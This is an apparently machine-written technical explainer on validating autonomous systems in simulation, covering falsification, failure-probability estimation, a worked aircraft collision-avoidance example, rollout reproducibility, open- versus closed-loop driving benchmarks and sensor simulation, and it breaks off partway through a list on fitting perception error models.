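# Testing autonomous systems in simulation: the sensor, agent and environment loop, and what its rollouts can show

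## Why a policy is tested in simulation, and what counts as passing

Before deploying an autonomous system, engineers test it in simulation. They run its decision rule many times in a computer model of the world it will work in, and check each run against a written statement of how the system should behave. This matters most for machines whose mistakes can kill people, such as self-driving cars and aircraft collision-avoidance systems, but the same approach applies to robot arms and to software agents built on language models.

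A *policy* is the rule that turns a system's observations, and any memory of earlier ones, into actions. The *agent* is the part of the system that applies the policy, so it is the part under test. The *specification* is a written statement of what counts as passing. It must be exact enough for a program to read the record of a run and return pass or fail, and engineers often write it in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must hold at which times. A run that violates the specification is a *failure*.

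Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the example of a requirement that a test vehicle shall not collide with pedestrians. (Cyber-physical systems are those in which software and physical machinery interact over time.) Whether the car meets this requirement depends on the pedestrians as well as the car, so the test has to put them together and let each react to the other. A simulator for this test has an *environment*, which holds the true state of the world and updates it after every action, and a *sensor*, which turns that state into the usually incomplete or noisy observation that the agent, here the car, receives. One run of the loop is a *rollout*, and the record of its states, observations and actions is a *trajectory*. Sensor noise, a gust of wind or another driver's swerve enters the loop as a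 *disturbance*, and a *disturbance model* gives the probability of each.

Policies are tested in simulation because testing them in the real world can be dangerous and slow. To learn whether a collision-avoidance policy still works with ten seconds left, testers would have to fly two aircraft at each other repeatedly, using a prototype that may be wrong. Safety testing also often comes late in development, when failures have become so rare that a test fleet can cover an enormous distance without encountering one. In *The Evolution of Safety* (2025), an interview published by Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), the aeronautics professor Mykel Kochenderfer explains that testers need a statistically significant collection of failures before they can sort them into kinds and estimate how often they occur.

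A simulator can produce that collection, but Kochenderfer describes brute-force testing as running "tons and tons of simulations" before finding even one failure. Much of the research in this field is about finding failures with fewer simulations. Road testing is still necessary. He recommends rigorous simulation first, then a limited deployment, then correcting the simulator using data from that deployment, then a wider deployment. His example is Waymo, the robotaxi company, which drove many miles in a few places such as San Francisco before it expanded. The order matters because a coarse or unrealistic model can make a system look far safer or far more dangerous than it is.

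### Validation and verification

Systems engineers distinguish verification from validation. NASA's systems engineering handbook defines verification as showing that a product complies with each of its requirements, or "shall" statements, by test, analysis, inspection or demonstration. Validation confirms that the finished product meets its stakeholders' expectations. Corso and colleagues say validation requires the system to fulfill its purpose in the environment where it will operate.

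A system can meet its requirements and still not do what people wanted. Suppose a collision-avoidance system must issue an advisory whenever another aircraft comes within set altitude and time thresholds. A team can verify that the software does this every time and still have built a bad system, because the thresholds may leave pilots too little time to manoeuvre, or cause so many needless climbs that pilots stop following the advisories.

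By that standard, checking rollouts against a written specification looks much like verification. Corso and colleagues acknowledge that many of the algorithms serve both verification and validation, and they choose the word "validation" to stress that the tests put full-scale prototypes into simulated operating conditions. They reserve "formal verification" for a proof that the system is safe under all disturbances, which is stricter than NASA's sense of verification. A specification can itself be incomplete, and a post from Stanford AI Lab lists missing requirements among the things that testing uncovers, along with bugs and unexpected interactions between components. It is therefore useful to examine the trajectories themselves, including some that passed, as well as the number of failures.

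An optimal policy still needs testing, because it is optimal only for a particular model of how the world changes and a reward that somebody wrote down, and both can be wrong. *Algorithms for Decision Making* (Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, 2022), a textbook mostly about computing such policies, therefore includes a chapter on checking in simulation that the resulting behaviour is what people wanted.

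### Black boxes and white boxes

A white-box method uses knowledge of the system's internals. In model checking and automated theorem proving, which are both white-box methods, an engineer describes the system mathematically, and the method either finds a failure or proves that none exists. Such a proof is a much stronger result than any number of rollouts without a failure. However, the method must account for every possible execution, and the work grows quickly with the size of the system. Researchers have formally verified properties of small neural networks by analysing their weights, but networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for these techniques.

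A black-box method needs only the ability to run the system: disturbances go in, a trajectory comes out. Corso and colleagues call a system a black box if its model is unknown *or* too complex to reason about explicitly, and the second half of that definition is the important one for modern systems. A company may hold every weight of its driving network and still have to test it as a black box, because knowing the weights does not help. (Gray-box systems lie in between.)

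Testers also differ in how much of the rest of the loop they can see. Some search methods need the environment's state at every step, while others do not. Stanford AI Lab describes a study in which Ritchie Lee and colleagues found failures of an aircraft collision-avoidance system without access to the simulator's state. They could control the simulator only by choosing the seed of its random number generator. A setup like this lets an outside body test a product whose maker does not want to reveal how it works.

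A tester can show that a failure exists by producing one in a rollout. Black-box testing cannot prove that a system of any complexity is free of failures, because covering every case might take a prohibitively large or even infinite number of rollouts. Each rollout without a failure only increases the tester's confidence that none exists.

### Three tasks, and what a pass would mean

Researchers divide the work into three tasks. *Falsification* means searching for any sequence of disturbances that makes the system fail. *Most-likely failure analysis* means searching for the failure that is most probable under the disturbance model. *Failure probability estimation* means calculating the probability that a rollout drawn from the disturbance model is a failure.

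Falsification requires the least from the tester because it needs no probabilities, and it suits the stage when engineers are looking for failures nobody had thought of. But it often succeeds too easily. According to *Approximate methods for validating autonomous systems in simulation*, a Stanford thesis, a search that is free to choose the disturbances can almost always force a failure. No driving policy can avoid a pedestrian who sprints into the road from behind a van half a second before the car arrives, so the engineer learns little from that failure. Looking for the most likely failure directs the search towards events that might actually happen. Certification needs the third task, because a regulator deciding whether to allow a system into service wants to know how often it will fail.

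The last two tasks depend on the disturbance model, which people build from operating data or expert judgement. If the model treats sudden braking by the car ahead as rarer than it is, the estimated failure probability can be too low, and running more rollouts will not correct it.

Corso and colleagues accept either of two grounds for deeming a system safe: the testers found no failure after adequately exploring the possible disturbances, or they found a failure probability below an acceptable threshold. "Adequately" has no agreed meaning, and Stanford AI Lab lists as an open problem how sure anyone can be that a system is safe when the search has found no failure. People must also set the threshold by judging how much harm is acceptable, because the mathematics does not supply it. In the interview with Stanford HAI, Kochenderfer says only that simulation can help build a safety case, a reasoned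 argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Testers can always run another simulation, and they have no hard guarantee that the model did not miss something.

### Where the framework comes from

Falsification, temporal logic and rare-event statistics each have a longer history in other fields. The procedure used here, which combines them, comes largely from Kochenderfer's group at Stanford. Kochenderfer previously worked on airspace modelling and collision avoidance at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, which led to ACAS X, an onboard system that detects nearby aircraft and recommends manoeuvres to pilots. This aviation background helps explain the framework's emphasis on very small probabilities and its assumption that failure is a physical event that can be defined in metres.

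The survey by Corso and colleagues, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in 2021, sets out the three tasks and sorts the algorithms for each. The 2022 textbook's chapter, *Policy Validation*, covers similar ground more briefly and works through a small aircraft problem. A full textbook, *Algorithms for Validation*, by Kochenderfer, Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and Robert Moss, was available as a preprint by May 2025. The bookseller Schweitzer's listing (2026) dates the 442-page MIT Press edition to about 10 November 2026. According to Penguin Random House, the book begins with how to formulate a validation problem, then covers methods that sample rollouts, followed by formal methods, explainability and the monitoring of systems while they run. Kochenderfer told Stanford HAI that he wrote it because he worried that people would come to depend on AI systems before anyone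 properly understood them.

### The running example: climb, descend or do nothing

Two aircraft are approaching each other head-on. One carries a system that can advise its pilot to climb or descend. The other, the intruder, closes at a constant horizontal speed, so only their vertical separation when they meet is uncertain. Kochenderfer and colleagues describe this as a highly simplified version of the real design problem. In the real problem, pilots may respond late or weakly, transponders report positions with some error, and other aircraft may behave unexpectedly.

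Four variables make up the state:

- *h*, the altitude of our aircraft relative to the intruder, in metres (positive when ours is higher);
- *ḣ*, the vertical rate of our aircraft, in metres per second;
- *a*<sub>prev</sub>, the previous advisory;
- *t*<sub>col</sub>, the time to potential collision, in seconds.

Each second, the agent chooses one of three actions: no advisory, climb at 5 m/s, or descend at 5 m/s. The aircraft cannot change its vertical speed instantly, because the model limits its vertical acceleration to 1 m/s². The disturbance is a random vertical acceleration of −2, 0 or +2 m/s², applied to the aircraft each second with probabilities 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A collision occurs if the two aircraft are within 50 m of each other vertically when *t*<sub>col</sub> reaches zero, and the specification is that this never happens.

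Even this small model allows a great many trajectories. With three possible disturbances each second for forty seconds, there are 3<sup>40</sup> sequences, or about 12 billion billion. The model also shows why an engineer learns little from falsification alone. The random acceleration can be twice as strong as the aircraft's own response, so a search that can choose every disturbance can, given enough time, steer our aircraft into the intruder whatever the policy advises. Such a sequence may be very improbable. Ten particular 2 m/s² pushes in a row, for example, have a probability of 0.25<sup>10</sup>, or about one in a million.

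*Policy Validation* sets two policies side by side. The first is a simple rule with two thresholds. It issues an advisory if

|*h*| < 50 m and *t*<sub>col</sub> < 30 s,

and the advisory is to climb if our aircraft is the higher of the two and to descend otherwise. Anyone can read this rule and predict what it will do. It takes no account of the vertical rate, however. Take an aircraft that is 40 m above the intruder and climbing at 5 m/s with 29 seconds to go. Undisturbed, it would pass 185 m clear, and the rule tells it to climb regardless. Another aircraft, 60 m below and climbing at the same rate with 20 seconds left, is on course to pass only 40 m above the intruder, which counts as a collision. The rule stays silent until the gap has shrunk below 50 m.

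The second policy is computed by optimisation. The designer assigns a penalty of 1 to a collision and 0.01 to each change of advisory, and a computer finds the action with the lowest expected total penalty in every state. It uses dynamic programming, working backwards from the moment of meeting. At *t*<sub>col</sub> = 0 the penalty for each altitude is known. For one second earlier, the computer tries each of the three actions, averages over the three possible disturbances, and keeps the best action. It then repeats this for each earlier second. This is simple because *t*<sub>col</sub> always falls by one second per step, whatever the agent does. Altitude and vertical rate vary continuously, so the computer solves the problem on a grid of values and interpolates between them.

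The optimised policy uses all four variables, so its advice depends on where the aircraft is heading as well as where it is. But it is optimal only with respect to the two penalties, 1 for a collision and 0.01 for a change of advisory. Under these penalties, an extra change is worth making only if it lowers the probability of collision by more than one percentage point. That is a very large risk to leave in place for a system in continuous use around the world, and the optimisation would leave it there even if the code had no errors.

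## One step of the loop, and how steps become a rollout

A simulator moves time forward in short steps. In each step it runs the sensor, then the agent, then the environment. If *s*<sub>t</sub> is the true state at step *t*, *o*<sub>t</sub> the observation and *a*<sub>t</sub> the action, one step consists of three draws:

- sensor: *o*<sub>t</sub> ~ *p*(*o* | *s*<sub>t</sub>)
- agent: *a*<sub>t</sub> ~ π(*a* | *o*<sub>t</sub>)
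- environment: *s*<sub>t+1</sub> ~ *p*(*s* | *s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>)

"~" means that the value on the left is a random draw from the distribution on the right, the bar means "given", and π is the policy. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) write the loop this way in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, with extra terms for disturbances, which are introduced below.

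The environment uses the true state and the action but not the observation, so a sensor error can affect the world only by changing what the agent does. Any of the three draws can be deterministic, meaning its distribution puts all its probability on one value. The two-threshold rule for aircraft is deterministic because the same reading and the same time to collision always produce the same advisory.

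### The rollout as a program

A rollout repeats the step until something ends it:

```
function ROLLOUT(seed, T)
    start the random number generator from seed
    clear the agent's memory
    s ← draw a starting state
    record ← empty list
    for t = 1 to T
        x  ← draw the disturbances for this step
        o  ← SENSOR(s, x)
        a  ← AGENT(o, x)
        s′ ← ENVIRONMENT(s, a, x)
        add (s, o, a, x) to record
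        s  ← s′
        if s is a stopping event, leave the loop
    add s and the reason for stopping to record
    return record
```

*T* is the time limit. A stopping event is a state after which there is nothing more to test, such as a collision or, in the aircraft example, a time to collision of zero. The last state has to be recorded separately because no action follows it, and it often determines whether the run passed.

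The program checks for a stopping event, such as a collision, once per step, so the step must be short enough to catch one. Two cars with a closing speed of 40 m/s get 20 m closer in half a second, so with half-second steps they can pass through each other between checks.

Stopping early also hides what would have happened later. The driving benchmark Odyssey ends a drive when the car leaves its route. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six published driving models on Odyssey and found that the models never reached 16 to 40% of the turns. In seven out of ten of these cases, the benchmark had already ended the drive, mostly because of an error at an earlier junction. If a tester counts only the turns a model attempted, a model that crashes early can look better than it is.

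### Four steps by hand

Take the two aircraft when they are four seconds from meeting. Ours is 38 m above the intruder and climbing at 2 m/s. It uses the two-threshold rule, which at this range advises a climb if the altitude reading is between 0 and 50 m and a descent if it is between −50 m and 0. Each step lasts one second and works as follows:

- The altitude changes by the present vertical rate.
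- The vertical rate then moves 1 m/s towards the advised +5 or −5 m/s.
- There are no gusts.

The new part is an altitude sensor that can be wrong. In run A every reading is correct. In run B the first reading is 45 m too low and the other three are correct.

| Time left | Run A: altitude, rate | Reading | Advisory | Run B: altitude, rate | Reading | Advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 38 m, 2 m/s | 38 m | climb | 38 m, 2 m/s | −7 m | descend |
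| 3 s | 40 m, 3 m/s | 40 m | climb | 40 m, 1 m/s | 40 m | climb |
| 2 s | 43 m, 4 m/s | 43 m | climb | 41 m, 2 m/s | 41 m | climb |
| 1 s | 47 m, 5 m/s | 47 m | climb | 43 m, 3 m/s | 43 m | climb |
| 0 s | 52 m, 5 m/s | | | 46 m, 4 m/s | | |

Run A passes because the aircraft are 52 m apart when they meet. Run B ends in a collision, with the aircraft 46 m apart. The wrong reading in run B turned a climb into a descent for one second, which left the aircraft 2 m/s slower than in run A. After that, the sensor was accurate and the advice was the same as in run A, but every later state was different and there was no time to make up the lost height.

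*Algorithms for Validation of Dynamical Systems*, a 2025 JuliaCon tutorial, uses a fuller version of this case, in which a series of observation errors leads a controller into a collision. The controller can be a neural network, which makes it much harder to guess from the policy which errors will cause a collision.

### How probable a trajectory is

To find the probability of a whole trajectory τ, multiply the probability of its starting state by the probabilities of all the draws that followed:

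*p*(τ) = *p*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) × ∏<sub>t</sub> *p*(*o*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>) × π(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *o*<sub>t</sub>) × *p*(*s*<sub>t+1</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>, *a*<sub>t</sub>)

The symbol ∏<sub>t</sub> means the product of the three terms after it over all steps. The version in *Policy Validation* has only the starting-state and environment terms, because its agent reads the state without error and follows a deterministic policy.

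Suppose the altitude sensor reads 45 m too low with probability 0.01 at each reading, independently of the other readings, and is correct otherwise. The chance of no gust in a given second is 0.5, as before, and the policy terms are all 1. Given the starting state, run A has probability 0.99<sup>4</sup> × 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.06. Run B has probability 0.01 × 0.99<sup>3</sup> × 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 0.0006. Run B is 99 times less likely only because one sensor term differs.

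The probability of a single trajectory means little on its own. An uneventful forty seconds without a gust has a probability of about one in a trillion, because so many other trajectories are possible. Engineers therefore compare one trajectory's probability with another's, or add up the probabilities of all the trajectories that fail.

The assumption of independent errors can also mislead. It gives four bad readings in a row a probability of one in a hundred million, but an altimeter that sticks when it fails would produce them far more often. To model that, the tester has to include the altimeter's condition in the state, so that one fault lasts for several steps.

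### Moving the chance into disturbances

So far each component makes its own random draws. It is usually more convenient to draw all the random numbers separately and pass them in, as the program above does with *x*. The reading is then the true altitude plus an error, and *x* includes both that error and the gust. A policy that climbs with probability 0.7 can also use a number from *x*, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and climb if it is below 0.7.

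Once the three components contain no randomness, the starting state and the disturbances determine everything that happens. Corso and colleagues write this as **s** = *f*(**x**), where **x** is the sequence of disturbances, **s** is the sequence of states and *f* is the simulator with the agent inside it. Run B is what *f* returns for sensor errors of −45, 0, 0 and 0 m and no gusts, so anyone with the starting state and those numbers can reproduce the collision.

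The probability becomes simpler as well. The sensor, policy and environment terms are now all 1, and what remains is

*p*(τ) = *p*(*s*<sub>1</sub>) × ∏<sub>t</sub> *d*(*x*<sub>t</sub> | *s*<sub>t</sub>)

where *d* is the disturbance model. Delecki and colleagues let it depend on the state, since a gust may be likelier at one altitude than at another. Nobody needs to know the probabilities inside the agent to use this formula, so it works for a black box. It is also what makes reweighting possible when a tester deliberately samples bad luck more often than it occurs.

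A computer can store a single integer, the seed, instead of every disturbance. Its random number generator calculates a long sequence from the seed, and the same seed always gives the same sequence. Seeds alone were therefore enough for Lee's team in their search for aircraft collisions.

Separate random number generators for the sensor, the agent and the environment help when comparing policies. If all three share one generator, a new policy that draws one extra random number shifts every later draw. The old and new policies then face different gusts of wind, so the difference between their results is partly due to chance.

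### When the same seed gives a different run

Rerunning a simulation with the same seed often does not reproduce the run. In CARLA, a widely used open-source driving simulator, pedestrians move differently each time the same seed is used, according to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025). *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) lists concurrency, physics calculations and image rendering among the causes of such differences in simulators generally.

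Real-time clocks are one reason identical simulations can give different results. Many robots use ROS 2, a framework in which each component is a separate program that exchanges messages with the others. If the programs do not wait for one another, a message that takes slightly longer on a busy computer can miss one control cycle and take effect in the next. *Analyzing the Impact of Simulation Fidelity on the Evaluation of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that 30 runs of an identically configured driving simulation gave varying results even with the sensor noise switched off. It traces the variation to asynchronous ROS 2 programs and to a non-deterministic solver in the car's motion controller.

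Parallel hardware can also make runs differ. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of additions can affect the last digits. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many small processors, and the order in which their results arrive can change from run to run. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (2025) warns that for this reason a fixed seed does not guarantee identical runs in Isaac Gym, a simulator that runs thousands of robot environments at once on a graphics processor.

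The motion of soft bodies is chaotic, so it can amplify a rounding difference in the sixteenth digit into a plainly different outcome. *PhysLDM* (2026) tests the effect of such differences by dropping a simulated soft tennis racket five times on the same processor, from byte-identical inputs. A policy with thresholds can also amplify a tiny difference. For example, the two-threshold rule gives an advisory at 49.999999 m and none at 50.000001 m.

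This leftover randomness acts as a disturbance that the tester neither sampled nor recorded. A failure rate averaged over many runs can still be reliable, as long as the extra variation does not favour one outcome. Reproducing a particular failure is harder. The tester should keep the full trajectory as well as the seed, and rerun the failing disturbances several times to see how often the failure recurs. These reruns can be slow. The CARLA runs in *Using Causal Inference* took about 13 minutes each on average, and the longest took more than two hours to simulate a few minutes of driving. *GPUSimBench* (2026) measures how much results vary between runs and between parallel copies, and argues that benchmarks have neglected such properties of the simulator while concentrating on speed and task success.

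### Where one component ends and the next begins

The equations do not specify which parts of a real machine count as the sensor and which as the agent. In a self-driving car, a camera produces an image, a neural network finds the pedestrians in it, and a planner chooses a path. The network can count as part of either the sensor or the agent.

If the network is part of the agent, the simulator has to produce realistic images, and the test can expose the network's mistakes. If it is part of the sensor, the simulator can skip the images and give the planner a list of pedestrian positions with some errors added. That is much faster, but the test includes only the perception mistakes that somebody thought to put into the error model. Passing it shows that the planner copes with those errors, though the network might still fail to detect a pedestrian in a dark coat.

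Filtering the sensor readings can also change the outcome. The example simulator in the documentation of drl-ast, a software package for this kind of testing, adds noise to a car's sensor readings and then smooths them with an alpha-beta tracker, which predicts the next reading and corrects its prediction by a fixed fraction of the error. If the aircraft example included a tracker with a fraction of one half, it would predict 38 m, receive −7 m, and settle on 15.5 m. The advice would still be to climb, later readings would raise the estimate again, and run B would no longer end in a collision. Leaving out a tracker that the real aircraft has therefore produces a failure that would not happen in flight, and including one that the aircraft lacks hides a failure that would.

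If the agent has a tracker, its action depends on earlier observations as well as the latest one, and the policy term becomes π(*a*<sub>t</sub> | *o*<sub>1</sub>, …, *o*<sub>t</sub>). The program must clear the tracker's memory before each rollout, or one run will influence the next. Search methods that restart from the middle of a trajectory must save the memory along with the state, because the state alone no longer determines what the agent will do. The optimised aircraft policy avoids this problem because the agent's memory, the previous advisory, is one of the four variables in the environment's state.

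The simulator has to generate the observations during the run. *Falsification of Autonomous Systems in Rich Environments* (2024) criticises the common practice of treating the sensor signal as an input that the tester can write in advance. A camera's images depend on where the vehicle has driven, so the simulator cannot generate the signal for the tenth second until it has simulated the first nine.

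### Delays and the order of updates

The basic loop assumes that the agent observes, decides and acts instantly. If the pilot in run A instead follows each advisory one second late, the altitudes become 38, 40, 42, 45 and 49 m. The run, which had passed, now results in a collision, even though every reading is correct and every advisory is unchanged.

The order in which the program updates altitude and vertical rate can change a run's verdict. The worked example updates the altitude first. If run A starts at 35 m instead of 38 m, it ends in a collision at 49 m. If the program updates the rate first, the same run ends at 52 m and passes. Both orders are valid approximations of continuous motion, and they agree more closely as the steps get shorter, so a verdict that depends on the order is a sign that the step is too long.

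Software tools differ on such points, often without the user noticing. MathWorks publishes an example that builds the same small environment in its two main products, MATLAB and Simulink, to show that the agent and the environment interact differently in each. Other tools make the timing explicit. In rex, a library for robot simulation, the user connects the sensor, agent and actuator as separate parts and gives each connection its own random delay. The sample code draws delays of around two milliseconds and lets the agent keep the last three sensor messages. A tester can sample, record and replay these delays like any other disturbance.

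Engineers usually introduce the real product in stages. In a *software-in-the-loop* test, the code that will ship runs on an ordinary computer connected to the simulated world. In a *hardware-in-the-loop* test, it runs on the actual onboard computer, and the simulator supplies the signals that real sensors would send. Hardware-in-the-loop tests can reveal an overloaded processor or a late message that software-in-the-loop tests may miss. But real hardware cannot run faster than real time, so ten thousand encounters of forty seconds each would take more than four and a half days on one test rig. Running on a real clock also brings back the problem of runs that do not repeat exactly.

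### Open-loop tests on recorded data

An open-loop test leaves out the loop and takes fewer resources to run. The tester gives the policy observations recorded during past operation and compares its actions with what the human driver or pilot did. The policy's actions don't affect the next observation, which has already been recorded.

Suppose the tester lowers the first reading in a recording of run A by 45 m. The policy now advises descend, climb, climb, climb. This matches the recording three times out of four, and the recorded aircraft still passes 52 m from the intruder. In the closed loop, the same policy with the same bad reading leads to a collision.

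*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives several reasons why open-loop and closed-loop tests disagree. Open-loop tests contain only situations that the expert got into, and the recorded traffic does not react. They also often penalise an action that differs from the expert's but is just as good. Closed-loop scores depend on the vehicle's controller and the simulator's physics, so not every disagreement is due to the recording.

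Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025), in *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, compared open-loop measures with closed-loop scores for 83 driving planners, 37 rule-based and 46 learned. The closed-loop scores came from eight-second runs in nuPlan, a simulator built from recorded traffic. The average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path had almost no correlation with these scores, and neither did nuPlan's own open-loop score.

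A third measure correlated much better with the closed-loop score. The planner made one four-second plan, and a simple simulation carried it out without giving the planner new observations. The resulting score reflected collisions, leaving the road, progress and similar outcomes. Its correlation with the closed-loop score was 0.83, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. Cao and colleagues then added a second stage, in which the planner also had to plan from positions near where the human's four seconds ended, up to 2 m to either side. The positions closest to the end of the planner's own first plan counted most. This raised the correlation to 0.89. The second stage tests whether a planner can recover from a small deviation, which replaying a plain recording never tests.

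These planners received the true positions of everything around them, so the result does not cover mistakes in perception. Eight seconds is also too short for many errors to build up.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in published results for models that drive from sensor data. It measured closed-loop driving by the driving score on Bench2Drive, a set of 220 short routes in CARLA. Among seven methods, distance from the human path had a rank correlation of −0.36 with the driving score, too weak to distinguish from chance in such a small sample. Among eight methods, the score from NAVSIM, a benchmark that simulates a single four-second plan, had a rank correlation of 0.90 with the driving score.

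One exception was a method named SafeDrive, which had the best NAVSIM results for avoiding collisions and staying on the road. It came third of the eight on NAVSIM overall but fifth in the closed loop. Wang and colleagues argue that it lost points there because its caution made it drive too slowly. They also note that the same model's Bench2Drive score can vary by about 5 points between seeds, and that most published scores come from a single run.

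An open-loop score that correlates highly with success across very different policies may still fail to distinguish between similar ones. *WorldToken* (2026) reports a rank correlation of −0.98 across 50 policies between a policy's open-loop error on held-out expert data and its success in simulated household tasks, but cautions that this describes the overall trend and not the order of neighbouring policies.

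*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026) tested that distinction on a real robot arm, with 930 attempts to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. Within each type of policy, those with lower error on held-out demonstrations succeeded more often. But the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well, and among policies trained on the same demonstrations the relationship between error and success disappeared. More data had both lowered the error and raised the success rate. The near-perfect trend in *WorldToken* may have a similar explanation.

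The policy with the lowest error in Cowling's study succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts. In 96% of attempts, the arm never left its resting position. The demonstrations could not have revealed this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. The policies' errors are not strictly comparable, since Cowling measured them over different lengths of time, but two of the policies can be compared fairly. With 200 demonstrations each, their errors were nearly equal, at 4.98 and 5.11, yet one succeeded in 38% of attempts and the other in 73%. Almost all of the difference in success came from how often the arm started moving.

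For self-driving cars, the clearest recent evidence comes from Gao and colleagues' tests of ordinary turns. On NAVSIM, four leading models' plans for turns succeeded in 86 to 95% of cases. In closed-loop simulators built from real driving recordings, the same models completed 9 to 68% of turns, depending on the model and the simulator, even though the closed-loop pass rule was more lenient. The recorded human drives passed in 88 to 100% of cases.

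Many of the failures came from small heading errors inside the junction. Gao and colleagues reran turns that a model had completed, but rotated the car by 4° as it entered. A rotation to one side made each of the three models they tested this way fail between a fifth and a third of those turns, while moving the car 5 cm sideways had almost no effect. On failed turns, they corrected each plan by the car's current heading error, typically less than 2°, and about half then succeeded. The same correction in a random direction rescued only 3 of 71.

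In one study, researchers trained an open-source lane-keeping model to make turns, first on recorded drives and then on situations it had reached through its own driving. Its pass rate in one of three simulators rose from 19% to 51% after the first stage and to 76% after the second. Leaving out the examples from the model's own driving lowered its pass rate by 9 to 15 percentage points across the three simulators.

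## Simulating what the agent senses

A simulator can model an altimeter by just adding an error to the true altitude, as in the collision example. Simulating what a self-driving car senses is much harder. The car's cameras and lidar (a sensor that measures distances by timing laser pulses) produce millions of numbers per second, and its perception software turns them into a list of nearby objects.

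If engineers count that software as part of the agent, they have to simulate the raw signals for it. If they count it as part of the sensor, they can use a *perception error model*, a program that adds errors directly to the list of objects.

### Producing the raw signals

A signal-level simulator needs a detailed description of the scene, including shapes, materials and lighting, as well as the position and settings of each sensor. Its output has the same format as the real sensor's, which is an image for a camera and a *point cloud* (the set of points where the laser pulses hit something) for a lidar. In the traditional method, which comes from computer games, artists build 3D models of streets and vehicles, and graphics software draws them from the camera's position.

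The computing required and the typical faults depend on the sensor. Johansson (2021), in *Machine Learning Based Methods for Virtual Validation of Autonomous Driving*, notes that simulating a radar's electromagnetic field can be highly accurate but takes a lot of computing. Tracing the path of each lidar pulse can run at close to real time, but the result may mislead if the simulator models surface materials badly. A simulated camera has to match the real one's resolution and frame rate, which is one reason the approach scales poorly, according to Piazzoni, Cherian and colleagues (2023) in *PEM*. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) reports that many simulators built for speed assume an idealised pinhole camera and leave out delays, the slow drift of motion sensors and GPS errors from reflected signals.

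The simulated scene can also be wrong. *Fixing the Twin, Not the Detector* (2026) measured the faults in a digital twin, a simulated copy of a real place, used for roadside lidar. Cars in the twin were 15% shorter than real cars and had half as many lidar points, and trucks were 2.6 m too short. The twin also lacked street clutter, so a test inside it could not have shown a detector mistaking that clutter for pedestrians. When a detector trained on simulated data processed real recordings, two thirds of the pedestrians it reported with confidence were pieces of such clutter.

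### Rebuilding a recorded street

Newer simulators reconstruct the scene from a recorded drive. One technique, the neural radiance field (NeRF), trains a neural network to give the colour and density at any point in the scene, then renders each pixel by following a ray through it. Another, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as a very large number of soft-edged coloured blobs, which a graphics processor can draw much faster. Both can show the street from positions where the recording car never was, as a closed-loop test requires.

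NVIDIA's *Instant NuRec* (2026) takes images from one to five cameras, and each camera's position, and produces a static layer of roads and buildings, a moving layer of vehicles and pedestrians, and a sky. Earlier methods fitted each scene separately, which could take hours, but this one rebuilds 10 to 20 seconds of driving in about 1.5 seconds. Video models can also generate driving footage, but they output only pixels, so the planner has no explicit 3D scene in which to move the camera freely.

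Rendering speed varies widely. In *SaLF*, Chen, Haines and colleagues (2025) compared several systems on the same type of graphics card. UniSim and NeuRAD, both based on NeRFs, took 1.7 and 3.5 hours to rebuild a scene and then drew fewer than two camera images per second. Their own system, SaLF, which divides the scene into small cubes, took about 19 minutes and drew 54 images per second, but its median lidar distance error was 14 cm, compared with 8.5 cm for NeuRAD. A Gaussian-splatting system drew 115 images per second but could not simulate lidar.

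Timing is a common source of error in these systems. A spinning lidar typically takes about a tenth of a second to complete a sweep, and a car closing at 40 m/s gets 4 m closer in that time. A simulator that captures the whole sweep at one instant leaves out the distortion this motion causes, which real perception software has to handle. Some of a real lidar's pulses also never return from the surface they hit. In Chen and colleagues' tests, a larger version of SaLF was 92.7% accurate at predicting which pulses would be lost, and NeuRAD was 96.2% accurate.

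### Skipping the signals

A perception error model takes the true list of objects and returns the list that the perception software might have reported. Piazzoni and colleagues write this as

PEM(*W*) ≈ *W* + *E*,

where *W* is the true world and *E* is the error. *E* can include missed objects, false detections, wrong positions and wrong labels. The model stands in for the sensors and the perception software together, so it needs no images and very little computing. Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2024), in *EMPERROR*, built a fairly elaborate one from a neural network, and it still processed about 190 scenes per second on an older graphics card.

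Working with object lists also makes it easier to search for failures. *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment* (Moss, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) modelled sensor errors in the perceived state of the world because a search over every pixel or lidar point would have had too many possibilities to try.

Some error models come from geometry alone. For a robot boat that collects floating waste, *Sim-to-Real Transfer and Robustness Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Control with Integrated Perception* (2026) describes a simulator that projects each target's true position into the camera image and then back onto the water. Testers can add pixel noise or a wrong camera tilt to these projections. With the camera 1 m above the water and a target 10 m away, software that assumes the camera points 1° further down than it does will place the target at 8.5 m. An error of 1° the other way gives 12.1 m. The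 tilt error is the same in every frame, so averaging over frames does not remove it.

According to a study of emergency braking cited by Piazzoni and colleagues, simulation need not be photorealistic as long as the planner receives the same distribution of errors as in reality. This condition is hard to meet, and whether a model meets it depends on how well its builders fitted it to data.

### Fitting an error model

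Piazzoni and colleagues fitted their model to nuScenes, a public collection of 1,000 twenty-second recordings from Boston and Singapore. Human annotations give the true objects twice per second. The fitting has four steps:

1. Run the perception software on the recorded signals and save the objects it reports. The team used Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software.
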